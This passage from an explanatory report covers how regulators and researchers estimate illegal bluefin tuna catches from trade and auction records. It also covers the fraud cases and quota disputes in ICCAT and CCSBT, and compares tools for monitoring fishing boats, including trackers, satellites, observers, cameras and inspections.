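Trade records provide a check, because most of the catch crosses a border. The basic conversion is:

weight at capture = T × k × (p/g + 1 − p)

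T is the weight of the traded product, and k converts it to the weight of whole fish. The share of that whole weight that comes from farms is p, and g is the farmed fish's final weight divided by their weight at capture. Suppose customs officers record 1,000 tonnes of product, k is 1.45, 60 percent of the whole weight is farmed, and the farmed fish gained 20 percent in weight after capture. The boats must have caught 1,450 × (0.6/1.2 + 0.4), or 1,305 tonnes.

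ICCAT's scientists used trade documents to estimate the yearly catch at about 37,000 to 42,000 tonnes. They considered this very conservative because it assumed that every tuna caught in the Mediterranean went to a farm. WWF had estimated the 2007 catch at 56,149 tonnes. When ICCAT's scientists asked WWF's researchers to try other assumptions about local consumption, weight conversion and double counting, the researchers got a range of 39,000 to 56,000 tonnes.

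The scientists kept to their estimate of about 50,000 tonnes a year for 2006 and 2007, "or even higher". The widely repeated figure of 61,000 tonnes is at the top of the range, but every estimate is well above the limit. World Fishing reported that the environmental group Oceana used the 61,000 figure to call 51 percent of the 2007 catch illegal. That share is slightly too high even if fleets did catch 61,000 tonnes, because some countries could lawfully carry over unused quota from earlier years.

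### Did the overcatch continue after 2007?

ICCAT's scientists thought that catches fell sharply in 2008 and 2009 and that little fishing above the quotas remained. But Mielgo Bregazzi compared trade records with the quotas and found a growing gap. The table shows the tonnages that these percentages imply. The 2009 percentage comes from Gagern and colleagues, who attribute it to the report.

| Year | Quotas after adjustments | Estimated excess | Implied catch | Implied excess |
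|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 29,082 t | 31% | About 38,100 t | About 9,000 t |
| 2009 | 21,780 t | 75% | About 38,100 t | About 16,300 t |
| 2010 | 13,525 t | 141% | About 32,600 t | About 19,100 t |

The percentages rise so steeply mainly because ICCAT cut the quotas by more than half. Mielgo Bregazzi agreed that the total catch, legal and illegal, had dropped significantly, and credited lower quotas, planned cuts to the fleet, a shorter season and the ban on spotter planes. The dispute was over whether the catch had fallen as far as the quotas.

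The scientists' evidence that catches had dropped came partly from the countries' own reports. Declared catches for 2010 were well below the limit, but some members had not reported, according to Earthdive's *Med Bluefin tuna catch ‘unabated’*. Reports that match the quota are weak evidence of compliance in this fishery, because reported catches had also been close to the limit when actual catches were far above it.

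Gagern and colleagues tried to settle the question with monthly trade data from 25 countries. They estimated that catches exceeded quotas by 44 percent from 2005 to 2011, and by 57 percent from 2008 to 2011. These figures depend heavily on one choice. When an exporting country and an importing country recorded different amounts for the same trade, the researchers used the larger number, reasoning that both sides had motives to under-report. They also calculated the excess in two other ways:

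| Figure used when records conflict | Excess over quotas, 2008 to 2011, with the preferred values for everything else | Range across all the values tested |
|---|---|---|
| The larger one | About 57% | 46% to 84% |
| The average | About 9% | 2% to 29% |
| The importer's | About −5% | −11% to 11% |

Using the larger figure detects deliberate under-reporting, but it can also count fish twice. If 100 tonnes leave Italy in June and reach Japan in August, the exporter records them in one quarter and the importer in the next, so the method counts 200 tonnes. Gagern and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that only highly questionable assumptions make the overcatch disappear. But in their own table, relying on import records alone brings the excess close to zero. An earlier version of their study put the excess for 2008 to 2011 at 77 percent, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Illegal Bluefin*.

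Fish held over in farms could explain more of the disagreement. Tuna prices fell rapidly in 2009, and someone in the industry told Gagern and colleagues that farms had kept fish in their cages until prices recovered. Researchers who use trade data have to guess when boats caught the fish. They would count a tuna caught in 2009 and sold in late 2010 against the much smaller 2010 quota. This would exaggerate the overcatch in 2010, and fish left over from the large 2007 catch could have the same effect on 2008.

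Other errors make the trade estimates too low. The estimates leave out smuggled and mislabelled fish, and Gagern and colleagues also excluded exports from Panama. Traders may have moved 18,704 tonnes of bluefin through Panama between 2000 and 2010 without reporting it to ICCAT.

Several of the high estimates also have a common origin. Pew published *Mind the Gap* and paid for the study by Gagern and colleagues, which builds on its method. The consultancy that produced WWF's fleet count also produced the earlier trade study that *Mind the Gap* updates. Some overcatch probably continued after 2007, but the evidence that total catches fell a lot is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage above the quotas.

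ICCAT's scientists nevertheless assumed in their 2012 stock assessment that there had been no illegal catch since 2008. They also recommended a working group to compare trade data with reported catches, which suggests they were not sure the assumption was right.

### Following the fish on paper

ICCAT first tried to trace bluefin in 1992, after Japanese trade data had shown that about 3,000 tonnes a year were coming from countries outside the commission. Members agreed that every imported bluefin must have a statistical document, which would help them estimate the real catch and detect catches that undermined the rules. In 1997 they compared these documents with reported catches and found considerable differences.

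The document had two large gaps, according to ICCAT's own history of its measures, circulated under CITES. It did not cover fish sold in the country that caught them, and it could not show how much tuna went into cages. The second gap became more serious as farming grew.

In 2007 ICCAT adopted a catch documentation scheme, a set of papers that follows each lot of fish from capture to sale. It covers exports, domestic sales and farmed fish. Members revised the scheme in 2008 and again in 2009, but fraud continued. Mielgo Bregazzi recounts that port authorities in La Maddalena, Italy, confirmed about 1,000 violations involving missing or falsified bluefin documents, worth roughly €4 million, and placed 70 people under investigation.

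In 2010, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published *The Black Market in Bluefin*, an investigation that valued the off-the-books trade between 1998 and 2007 at about $4 billion. Gagern and colleagues cite it in arguing that countries were enforcing the new scheme poorly.

Members promised to replace the paper records with an electronic system by March 2012, but Pew was still asking for it later that year. The system became mandatory in 2016. It requires officials to approve a record before the fish can move on, and stores the records in a central database, where officials can see whether a seller has used the same catch to cover two shipments. But if a crew understates the catch at the start, the number in the database will be wrong.

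ICCAT therefore also requires farms to film tuna with stereoscopic cameras as the fish enter the cages. A stereoscopic camera has two lenses, which let an operator measure a fish's length from the difference between the two images. Officials can then convert length to weight. For eastern bluefin longer than a metre, ICCAT's scientists used this formula in 2008:

weight in kilograms = 0.0000196 × (length in centimetres)^3.009

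By this formula, a tuna 200 centimetres long weighs about 165 kilograms and one 190 centimetres long weighs about 141, so measuring every fish 5 percent too short hides 14 percent of the catch by weight. The cameras are much better than a crew's guess, but they depend on honest operators and a representative sample of fish. They also don't record tuna that never pass in front of them.

### Operation Tarantelo

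In June 2018, Spanish police arrested 79 people over illegal trade in bluefin. The arrests followed Operation Tarantelo, an investigation with Europol, the EU's police agency, that also covered Portugal, France, Italy and Malta. Police seized about 80 tonnes of tuna, seven luxury vehicles and half a million euros in cash, according to National Geographic.

The traders brought fish from Maltese waters into Spain using papers issued for legal catches and authorised farms, FiskerForum reported, while fish from Italian waters arrived with no papers. Some tuna caught illegally off Spain was hidden under a false deck. According to Euro Weekly News' *FISHY BUSINESS* (2019), boats from at least seven countries had exceeded their quotas, and forged documents identified their catch as tuna fattened in Malta.

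Early reports put the illegal trade at about 2,500 tonnes a year, and MaltaToday's *Spanish police arrest 79 over illegally-caught tuna from Maltese quotas* cites a police estimate of €12.5 million in illegal gains a year. By 2019 the police estimated that 1,250 tonnes were smuggled into Spain and another 2,500 tonnes had forged papers, with a profit of €25 million. These are investigators' estimates, not findings by a court. Even the 2019 total of 3,750 tonnes is only about an eighth of the overcatch in 2007, if fleets caught 61,000 tonnes that year.

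*Huge fishing bust exposes weaknesses in bluefin tuna management* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2018) reports that Spanish police became suspicious after noticing unusual fishing and trading activity and learning that badly refrigerated bluefin had given people food poisoning. The documents do not seem to have exposed the network. In 2019 ICCAT set up a working group on the control and tracing of bluefin.

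## Japan's hidden catches of southern bluefin tuna

Sales at Japan's fish auctions revealed hidden catches of southern bluefin tuna. From 1985 to 2005, Japanese markets sold about 178,000 tonnes more than was officially reported as caught. Researchers also used trade records to estimate how much bluefin of a separate species Mediterranean fleets were hiding.

### A commission where every member has a veto

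The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) is the only one of the five tuna commissions that manages a single species, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern* (2025). Southern bluefin have one known spawning ground, south of Java. They first breed at 8 to 15 years old and can live past 40, so a depleted stock recovers slowly.

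Australia, Japan and New Zealand began limiting their catches informally in 1985 and turned the arrangement into a treaty that took effect in 1994. South Korea and Taiwan had joined by 2006. Decisions under the treaty require consensus or a unanimous vote of the members present, according to ISSF's *Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT)*.

Members often failed to agree on catch limits. From 1998 to 2003 they set no total limit, and in two of those years Japan raised its catch on its own for what it called experimental fishing. In 2005 they considered a cut of about 30 percent but agreed only to limit the next year's catch to 14,080 tonnes, according to Japan for Sustainability's *No Agreement Reached on Southern Bluefin Tuna Catch Reduction* (2006).

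### From suspicion to a joint review

The limits had little effect on Japan's longline boats until 1989, when the three countries cut them by about half. Suspicions of unreported catches began soon afterwards, according to *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (2008), by Polacheck and Davies of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. In December 1996 a surveillance plane found at least 50 longliners, 40 of them Japanese, in an area that Japan had closed to fishing. Japan tightened some of its rules, but the commission did little to check catches independently.

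An analysis submitted in the late 1990s suggested that Japanese markets sold more southern bluefin than the members' quotas allowed, but it was withdrawn because of doubts about the statistics. The Australian fishing industry kept collecting evidence. Australia's *Comparison of CCSBT Catch Data with Japanese Auction Sales of Frozen SBT* (2005) estimated that auction sales in 2002, 2003 and 2004 were 8,696 to 11,260 tonnes higher than reported catches implied.

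Japan had its own questions about tuna farms at Port Lincoln in South Australia, and in 2005 it presented trade data on how fast the farmed fish grew. The two governments agreed to joint reviews of Japan's markets and Australia's farms, and the commission considered the results in July 2006.

### From auction records to an estimated catch

The market review started from the weight of frozen southern bluefin sold at auction. Reviewers subtracted fish that Japanese boats had not caught and repeat sales of the same fish, then added sales that bypassed the markets. They could not agree on the amount of double counting, so they gave two sets of estimates. *Japanese market update 2009* (Phillips and Begg, 2009) applied the method to later sales. The table shows its calculation for Tokyo's wholesale markets in 2006, in tonnes.

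| Step | More double counting | Less double counting |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen fish sold at auction | 6,722 | 6,722 |
| Subtract farmed fish (6.48%) | −436 | −436 |
| Subtract fish counted twice (6.7% or 1.8%) | −450 | −121 |
| Subtract wild imports (5% of the remainder) | −292 | −308 |
| Subtract fresh fish | −16 | −16 |
| Add sales outside the markets (15% of the final total) | +976 | +1,031 |
| Fish caught by Japanese boats, including joint ventures | 6,505 | 6,873 |

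The remaining steps turn these sales into a yearly catch:

1. Repeat the calculation for Yaizu, a fishing port, which adds 300 tonnes under the first assumption. The total is about 6,805 tonnes.
2. Divide by 0.79, the share of sales that Tokyo and Yaizu handle among the 14 markets in the review. This gives about 8,600 tonnes.
3. Convert the result to the weight of whole fish and add exports from Japan.
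4. Assign the fish to the years when boats caught them. Frozen tuna may stay in storage for up to two years, so Phillips and Begg assumed that 86 percent of each year's sales came from the previous year's catch.
5. Subtract the reported catch.

For fish caught in 2006, the estimates are 6,950 and 7,777 tonnes. Boats had reported 4,312, which leaves 2,638 to 3,465 tonnes unexplained.

The estimate of unreported catch is sensitive to assumptions because it is the difference between two large numbers. If 25 percent of sales bypassed the markets instead of 15 percent, the estimated total catch for 2006 would rise by 13 percent, but the unreported part by about 35 percent. Many of the assumed percentages came from expert opinion because few statistics existed.

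The 2006 review found a much larger gap for earlier years. Of the 178,000 tonnes, about 133,000 date from 1994 to 2005, an average of 11,000 tonnes a year above Japan's quota of 6,065 tonnes. Errors in the percentages could change these figures by thousands of tonnes a year, but probably could not explain the gap. The estimates also show almost no hidden catch from 1984 to 1988, before the limits constrained the Japanese fleet, though this depends on the assumed share of sales outside the markets.

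### What the two governments accepted

Market records could not show who had caught the extra fish. The commission's scientists assumed that Japanese longliners had caught a large share of them. Polacheck and Davies knew of no reports of large fleets from non-member countries on the main fishing grounds.

Japan did not accept the market review's findings, according to the New Zealand government's *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)*. Japan (2006) admitted a much smaller excess, reporting that its boats had exceeded their 2005 quota by 1,790 tonnes, or 30 percent. But Japan accepted a quota of 3,000 tonnes a year for five years, about half its previous quota. It could have blocked this cut under the consensus rule, so the evidence or the publicity probably made refusing too damaging.

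The farm review, *Independent Review of Australian Southern Bluefish Tuna Farming Operations Anomalies* (Battaglene, Fushimi and colleagues, 2006), was inconclusive. Australia's farms had probably reported the number of fish correctly, but the weights were less certain because the fish could gain or lose weight between capture and weighing, and the sample used to estimate their average weight might not be representative.

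Australia promised research to settle the matter and kept its full quota of 5,265 tonnes. World Fishing reported that Australia's fisheries minister, Eric Abetz, called the agreement "a major win for the Australian fishing industry" and said the review had confirmed a Japanese overcatch of up to 178,000 tonnes. The review had established roughly how much fish was unaccounted for, but it had not shown that Japan caught all of it.

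### Secret reports and lost trust

The commission kept both reviews confidential, but details of the market review emerged in August 2006 after Richard McLoughlin, the head of Australia's fisheries authority, discussed it at a university seminar. Business Recorder's *Japan breached tuna quota* (2006) reports that McLoughlin said Japan had caught 12,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year for 20 years and had "probably killed the stock". UPI's *Japan allegedly stole huge amount of tuna* (2006) quotes the complaint that Japanese delegates had spent 15 years "saying they are as pure as the driven snow".

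McLoughlin's account went further than the evidence, since the estimates show little hidden catch before 1989 and do not identify the boats. But outsiders could not check the account against the report. By October 2006, Japan and Australia were accusing each other of exceeding their limits, according to The Japan Times' *Tuna conservation commission meets*.

The distrust lasted for years. In 2008 Japan presented new market data suggesting that imported and farmed fish made up a larger share of sales than had been assumed, which would lower the estimate of unreported catch. Phillips and Begg thought this plausible but kept the old percentages, saying Japan had provided too little information about its survey. That year an independent reviewer also criticised a rule that let any single member bar an outside observer from the commission's meetings (CCSBT 2008).

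### Why hidden catches distort the science

Scientists judged the trend in the stock largely from the number of fish that Japanese longliners reported catching per 1,000 hooks. Polacheck's main concern in *Assessment of IUU fishing for Southern Bluefin Tuna* (2012) is that the same fleet probably took much of the unreported catch.

Suppose the boats actually catch four fish per 1,000 hooks every year. If crews report every fish until 1989, half of them from then until 2005, and all of them after that, the stock will appear from the logbooks to halve and then double, even though it stayed the same.

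The size of the error depends on where the hidden fish came from:

true catch rate = reported catch rate × (1 + sU/R)

If none of the unreported fish came from hooks recorded in the logbooks, the reported catch rate is correct, though scientists still have the wrong total catch. The commission's scientists thought it most realistic that 25 to 75 percent of the unreported fish came from those hooks. If the unreported catch was as large as the reported catch, that would make the true rate 25 to 75 percent higher than the reported one. They doubted that all the unreported fish came from recorded hooks, because that would mean catch rates like those of the 1970s, whereas other evidence indicated a much smaller stock.

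Polacheck and Davies found some support for a low value of s. Boats reported similar catch rates with and without observers, and boats in New Zealand waters, where observers covered nearly the whole Japanese fleet, reported catch rates no higher than those of boats nearby. Crews may instead have fished outside the official season, which covered at most 36 percent of the available fishing days. They may also have recorded southern bluefin as bigeye, since the two species are hard to tell apart once gutted and frozen. After 1989, reported fishing rose sharply in a part of the eastern Indian Ocean where both species live, enough to account for much of the missing catch.

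That possibility matters for other commissions too, because they use Japanese logbooks to assess bigeye and yellowfin. Mislabelled southern bluefin would be a small part of the total catch of those species, but false fishing locations could distort their catch rates. Polacheck called for minimum standards for checking data on catch, fishing effort and landings before scientists use the data.

When scientists added possible hidden catches to their models, the estimated spawning stock more than doubled, according to CCSBT's *Report on Biology, Stock Status and Management of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (2007). Only a larger stock could have supported such catches. The estimate of the stock's unfished size also rose, so the spawning stock was still only about 10 to 13 percent of its unfished level. In every scenario the scientists tested, the stock could recover only if the total catch fell below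 14,925 tonnes, the sum of the 2006 quotas.

Scientists had finished designing a management procedure in 2005, but members postponed it because it used the doubtful catch rates.

### Lower limits and slow reforms

In October 2006 members cut the total limit to 11,810 tonnes a year for 2007 to 2009. Japan's quota fell by 3,065 tonnes, almost as much as the total reduction of 3,115 tonnes. Japan also gave each boat its own quota instead of letting boats compete for a shared national one, and it required a tag on every fish.

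Members agreed to develop a catch documentation scheme, satellite tracking and controls on transferring fish at sea. The existing documents, like ICCAT's early trade papers, did not cover fish sold in the country that caught them, such as Japanese catches sold in Japan. By 2008 members still had no common catch documents or integrated tracking system, and had missed a July deadline for placing observers.

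Hidden catches nevertheless seem to have fallen. Phillips and Begg's estimates fall to between 1,047 and 1,601 tonnes for 2008. If the market estimates are roughly right, the total catch had halved since the early 2000s, although the official limit fell by only 21 percent. Much of the stock's later recovery may therefore have come from ending the overcatch.

The market method can no longer show whether the hidden catch has disappeared. *Verification of All Members' Catch through Monitoring of Southern Bluefin Tuna Product* (Clarke, 2022) reports that realistic errors in the method's assumptions changed the result by up to 2,000 tonnes in one test and 5,000 in another. Sales channels had changed since 2006, and Japan did not provide the landings data Clarke requested. Clarke concluded that the method's formula was unreliable and gave no new estimate.

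The commission's staff now compare catch documents, fish tags and trade statistics each year, according to CCSBT's *Secretariat’s Japanese Market Analyses 2025* (2025). Japan is still the best place to check for hidden catches, since CCSBT's *Distribution of Southern Bluefin Tuna in Japanese and Global markets* (2024) shows that 87 percent of the 2023 catch went there. Catch documents are due to become electronic on 1 April 2027.

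### The recovery and a puzzling catch rate

Members adopted a management procedure in 2011 and later replaced it with one that scientists had tested against plausible levels of illegal catch. The new procedure sets the annual catch limit for three years at a time. The limit for 2024 to 2026 was 20,647 tonnes a year, which was what the procedure calculated and the scientists recommended, according to CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025). Japan's share was 7,247 tonnes, more than it had before the 2006 cut.

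The 2026 assessment put the stock at 28 percent of its unfished reproductive output, with a range of 21 to 37 percent, up from 23 percent in 2023. Reproductive output weights the fish of each age by how much they contribute to breeding. CCSBT expects the stock to reach its rebuilding target by 2028, seven years early. The target is an even chance of exceeding 30 percent.

At its 33rd meeting, in Brussels from 5 to 8 October 2026, the commission set the limit for 2027 to 2029 at 23,647 tonnes a year, as the scientists had advised. The scientists had classed the unusually high catch rate for 2025 as an "exceptional circumstance", which called for a review of whether the procedure's result was still sound. They kept their recommendation because the overall trend was positive and they considered the risk to the stock low.

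A year earlier, the Australian paper *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (2025) had raised similar doubts about the newest catch rate then available. Japanese longliners were fishing in fewer places, so more of the estimate depended on assumptions about waters they no longer fished. They also seemed to be keeping or targeting more small fish. The paper reported little danger to the stock but warned of a large effect on the recommended limit.

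Better reporting after 2006 could have raised the catch rate at the time, but it would not explain a rise almost 20 years later. The new limit also leaves some room for error. It is 3,000 tonnes higher than the last one, the largest increase the procedure allows, but well below the estimated maximum sustainable yield of about 32,500 tonnes. CCSBT estimates that the stock is at about 99 percent of the size that would produce that yield.

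## Checking catches at sea with trackers, observers and satellites

Market records exposed Japan's hidden catches of southern bluefin years after the boats had landed the fish. Governments can also check boats while they fish or when they reach port, but the tools that cover the most boats track their location without recording what they catch.

| Tool | What it records | Who gets the data first | What it misses |
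|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel monitoring system (VMS) | Identity and position, typically every hour or two | Usually the country whose flag the boat flies | The catch; boats without a device |
| Automatic identification system (AIS) | Identity, position, course and speed, often every few seconds | Anyone with a receiver in range | The catch; boats that switch it off |
| Satellite radar | Ships, by day or night and through cloud | The satellite's operator, which may publish the images | Names, small boats and most of the high seas |
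| Night-light images | Bright lamps | The satellite's operator | Boats that fish without bright lamps |
| Human observer | Catch, discards and fishing methods | The agency that runs the programme | Events while the observer sleeps |
| Cameras on deck | Fish that the crew hauls in or throws back | Usually the flag country or its contractor | Anything out of view; some similar species |
| Inspection at sea | Hold, gear and logbook on one day | The inspecting country | The rest of the trip |
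| Inspection in port | Landed fish and papers | The port's country | Fish thrown back or moved to another ship |

### Trackers and public signals

A vessel monitoring system (VMS) reports a boat's position by satellite, usually to the fisheries authority of the boat's flag country. That authority can see whether the boat has entered a closed area or stayed out after the season ended. But the flag country has an interest in protecting its own fleet, and other countries may get the data late or not at all. The western Pacific tuna commission (WCPFC) avoids part of this problem by running its own VMS, which is included in the commission's *Snapshot of Commission Monitoring and Data Collection Tools*.

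If a tracker reports every two hours, a boat travelling at 10 knots could go 10 nautical miles into a closed area and come back between reports. Crews can also cut the tracker's power or block its antenna, then blame a fault.

Even a perfect record of a vessel's movements does not show what it caught. A purse seiner's speed and turns can show that it has probably set its net, but not whether the net held 20 tonnes of bluefin or 200. If longline crews record southern bluefin as bigeye, their position reports look the same as those of honest crews.

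AIS is a radio signal that ships broadcast to avoid collisions. Shore stations and satellites pick it up too, so researchers and campaigners can follow boats without asking a government. International rules generally require it on larger ships but leave most decisions about fishing boats to their flag countries. A crew can switch it off or broadcast a false identity, and satellites miss some signals in crowded waters.

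Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to distinguish crews turning off their AIS trackers from poor reception. They examined gaps of at least 12 hours in AIS signals from 2017 to 2019, more than 50 nautical miles from shore and in places where satellites normally received signals well. They found more than 55,000 gaps that they suspected were deliberate. These gaps lasted almost four days on average and hid about 4.9 million hours of vessel activity, up to 6 percent of the total. Many were near the waters of Argentina and West Africa and in the Northwest Pacific. Some crews may have been hiding from pirates or keeping good fishing grounds secret from competitors, so the 6 percent does not measure illegal fishing.

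ICCAT's members discussed AIS in June 2025, after the nonprofit Global Fishing Watch proposed it as a supplement to VMS. According to ICCAT's *Report of the 18th Meeting of the Working Group* (2025), the European Union supported the idea and Brazil said it already published both kinds of data. Japan objected to publishing boats' positions, which it considered commercially confidential. Guatemala feared that small differences between the two systems would help defendants in court. Senegal described an inspection in which officers could not identify a vessel because they had no AIS data.

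### Finding boats that send no signal

Satellites can find some of the boats that trackers miss. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, in which a ship stands out against the water. Ordinary photographs show more detail but need daylight and clear skies. Night-light sensors pick up the lamps that boats use to attract squid.

In *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) combined AIS with satellite photographs, radar and night images. They used the photographs and radar to find trawlers working in pairs, and the night images to find boats with bright lamps. They counted more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fishing in North Korean waters in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. Few of these vessels broadcast AIS signals. United Nations sanctions had barred North Korea from selling fishing rights since September 2017.

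The researchers estimated that these boats caught more than 164,000 tonnes of squid in the two years, worth over $440 million. That was about as much as Japan and South Korea together caught in their neighbouring waters. The boat count is stronger evidence than the tonnage, which also depends on assumptions about each boat's daily catch.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to find ships in satellite images from around the world, taken from 2017 to 2021, and matched them with AIS ship-tracking records. Between 72 and 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Many of these were around Africa and South Asia. About seven in ten of the fishing vessels in the images were in Asia and only about one in ten in Europe, although AIS alone suggested that the two had similar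 amounts of fishing.

An untracked boat may still be fishing legally, because its flag country may not require AIS or may track the boat through a VMS that outsiders cannot see. The images covered mainly coastal waters, about 15 percent of the ocean, so the figure of three-quarters does not apply to tuna fleets on the high seas. In *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas*, Seguin and colleagues (2025) used similar radar data and found industrial fishing vessels in 47 percent of the protected areas they studied. About two-thirds of the vessels were untracked. Some protected areas allow fishing, so these boats were not necessarily breaking the law.

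### Observers

An observer on board can record the species and size of the fish, what the crew throws back, and other details that satellites cannot. Commissions require far more observers on purse seiners than on longliners.

| Fleet | Minimum observer coverage |
|---|---|
| Large purse seiners in the eastern Pacific | 100% |
| Purse seiners in the tropical western Pacific | 100% |
| Purse seiners fishing for eastern Atlantic bluefin | 100% |
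| Longliners over 15 metres fishing for eastern Atlantic bluefin | 20% |
| Large longliners fishing for tropical tuna in the Atlantic | 10%, which may include cameras |
| Most other tuna longliners in the Atlantic and Pacific | 5% |

Purse seiners are large, have spare bunks and catch a lot of fish per trip, so an observer adds little to their costs. Concern about dolphins dying in tuna nets also led to full observer coverage of purse seiners in the eastern Pacific. Longliners are harder to put observers on because they are more numerous, often cramped, and can stay at sea for months.

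If observers cover a random share c of trips and a boat breaks a rule on k trips, the chance that an observer is aboard for at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

| Trips on which the boat breaks the rule | Chance with 5% coverage | Chance with 20% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |

These figures assume that crews behave the same way whether or not an observer is aboard. At any coverage below 100 percent, a crew can avoid being caught by breaking the rule only on trips without an observer.

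Low coverage also produces poor estimates of rare events. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips a year and catches a protected turtle on 10 of them. Observers on 50 trips have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no captures. If they see one, scientists who multiply by 20 to cover the whole fleet will estimate 20 captures, twice the true number.

ICCAT's scientists recommend 20 percent coverage for longliners that fish in the open ocean, according to Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF's *Call for the ICCAT to support stronger transparency and anti-IUU measures* (2026). The commission currently appears to miss many of the sharks that boats throw back. From 2016 to 2024 most members, including four of the ten that catch the most, reported that their boats had thrown back no sharks, according to Shark League's *Atlantic Tuna Commission Takes Inadequate Wait-and-See Approach to Shark Conservation*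 (2026). The League, a coalition of conservation groups, reasonably calls this implausible. Tuna longlines regularly hook sharks, and ICCAT forbids boats to keep several shark species.

Observers may live for months among people who could lose money because of what they write, with no police nearby and sometimes no private way to call for help. Crews have offered observers bribes and threatened them, and an observer whose next job depends on the boat's owner has another reason to stay quiet. Keith Davis, an experienced American observer, disappeared in 2015 from a ship that was collecting tuna from fishing boats in the eastern Pacific. The next year the WCPFC ordered boats to stop fishing and search for at least 72 hours if an observer goes missing.

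### Cameras on deck

Electronic monitoring uses cameras, a position receiver and often winch sensors that start recording when the crew hauls in the gear. Someone on shore later reviews all or part of the video. Cameras suit longliners well because the fish usually come aboard one at a time. They are worse at counting a purse seiner's catch, which arrives by the tonne. Crews can leave a lens dirty or discard fish out of view, and a camera cannot take tissue samples. At the June 2025 meeting, Senegal defended human observers partly because they can tell similar species apart, such as different hammerhead sharks.

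The cost of camera monitoring depends mostly on how much of the video people review. American regulators estimated that human monitors on Atlantic herring boats would cost owners up to $710 a day. The table applies that figure to a hypothetical longliner that fishes 200 days a year. The assumed camera costs are $10,000 for equipment that lasts five years, $4,000 a year for servicing and data, and $100 to review the video from each day's fishing.

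| Arrangement | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Observer on 5% of days | $7,100 |
| Observer on every day | $142,000 |
| Cameras on every day, 20% of days reviewed | $10,000 |
| Cameras on every day, all days reviewed | $26,000 |

On these assumptions, cameras cost somewhat more than today's minimum observer coverage but far less than full coverage. Reviewing 20 percent of the video can also discourage cheating on every trip, because a crew knows when an observer is aboard but not which days of video someone will review.

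Software may make it cheaper to review the video. An ICCAT pilot project that uses artificial intelligence to count bluefin and estimate their weight from video had made "extremely positive" progress by 2025. Governments still have to decide who owns the recordings and who pays. When the EU proposed cameras or observers on ships that process farmed bluefin, it wanted the operators to pay and the flag countries to analyse the video. Japan answered that the authorities responsible for the farms should do the checking.

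ICCAT set minimum standards for electronic monitoring in 2023, according to NOAA Fisheries' *ICCAT Adopts Key Measures to Ensure Science-based Management* (2023), but such standards do not require anyone to install a camera system.

### Boarding and port inspection

Inspectors who board a boat at sea can compare the logbook with the fish in the hold and check the gear before the crew has time to hide it. On the high seas they normally need the flag country's consent, which governments can give in advance by joining a boarding scheme. The flag country usually remains responsible for prosecuting violations, as it was under the Northwest Atlantic scheme during the turbot dispute.

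In the western Pacific, inspectors from members of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) work from ships on an official register. They boarded 99 vessels a total of 134 times in 2025, according to WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspections* (2026). The pandemic had cut boardings to 36 in 2020. Inspectors often found that crews were not using the lines that scare seabirds away from hooks. They also reported obscured vessel markings, poor working conditions and suspected under-reporting of catches. Longliners accounted for 424 of 461 boardings over five years, but support vessels had the highest rate of serious violations, at 50 percent.

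Boardings are expensive because they require a patrol ship, and inspectors see only one moment of a trip. Inspecting the catch in port is cheaper, and officers can weigh it as the crew unloads. The FAO's Port State Measures Agreement (2009) lets governments refuse entry or services to foreign boats they suspect of illegal fishing. Owners can then choose a port with lax controls, and inspectors there may not be able to tell where the boat caught its fish.

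Boats can also transfer their catch at sea to a cargo ship, which can mix fish from many boats before anyone inspects them. The WCPFC bans these transfers on the high seas unless the flag country decides that its boats cannot practicably operate without them. Blaha (2026), an independent fisheries adviser, says in *Good data, awkward numbers* that almost nobody treats the ban as the default, and that every attempt to revise the rule since 2017 has stalled. Blaha does praise the commission for putting its monitoring figures on public dashboards.

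The wording of a rule affects how easily port inspectors can enforce it. Since 2004, ICCAT has banned shark finning, in which crews cut off the fins and throw the body overboard. An inspector can check compliance at a glance if crews must land sharks with the fins attached, but has to match fins to bodies if they arrive separately.

### What ICCAT adopted and what it put off

In November 2025 ICCAT strengthened its port inspection rules and its register of vessels 20 metres or longer (ICCAT, 2025). It also adopted a measure on follow-up to joint inspections in the bluefin and Mediterranean swordfish fisheries. The EU had complained that inspections took a lot of money and staff, and that weak follow-up gave offenders the impression that they would go unpunished. Morocco had pointed out that the existing rules did not require a vessel's flag country to reply to the country that inspected it.

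ISSF's *Mixed Results at ICCAT 2025* (2025) reports that ICCAT members left minimum observer levels unchanged and set no date for monitoring all industrial tuna fishing. ISSF says long negotiations over bluefin quotas left less time for other reforms.

At the next annual meeting, from 16 to 23 November 2026, members agreed, after 18 years of attempts, on how to enforce the finning ban. Boats that land fresh sharks must keep the fins attached from 2027, according to The Maritime Executive's *Atlantic Tuna Commission Makes Some Progress in Enforcing Shark Finning Ban* (2026). Until 2030, boats that land frozen sharks may instead tie the fins to the bodies or label both with matching tags. These alternatives, which Japan sought, can continue after that if at least three countries consistently use them. The European Commission's *EU secures landmark ICCAT agreement to end shark finning* (2026)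 calls the deal a breakthrough, while the Shark League considers the alternatives largely untested and too complicated.

The compliance committee also agreed to examine suspiciously low numbers of reported shark discards and to take stronger action in 2027, which could lead to bans on keeping sharks. Work to extend electronic catch documents to bigeye and swordfish missed its 2026 deadline.

A general boarding scheme has taken longer. Canada has proposed one since 2021, and members came close to consensus in 2022, but in 2025 they could not agree to set up a working group on it. They discussed a draft scheme during 2026, and Oceana, Pew and WWF urged them to adopt one that November. The Shark League's summary of the results doesn't mention a scheme, though the group follows only sharks and rays.

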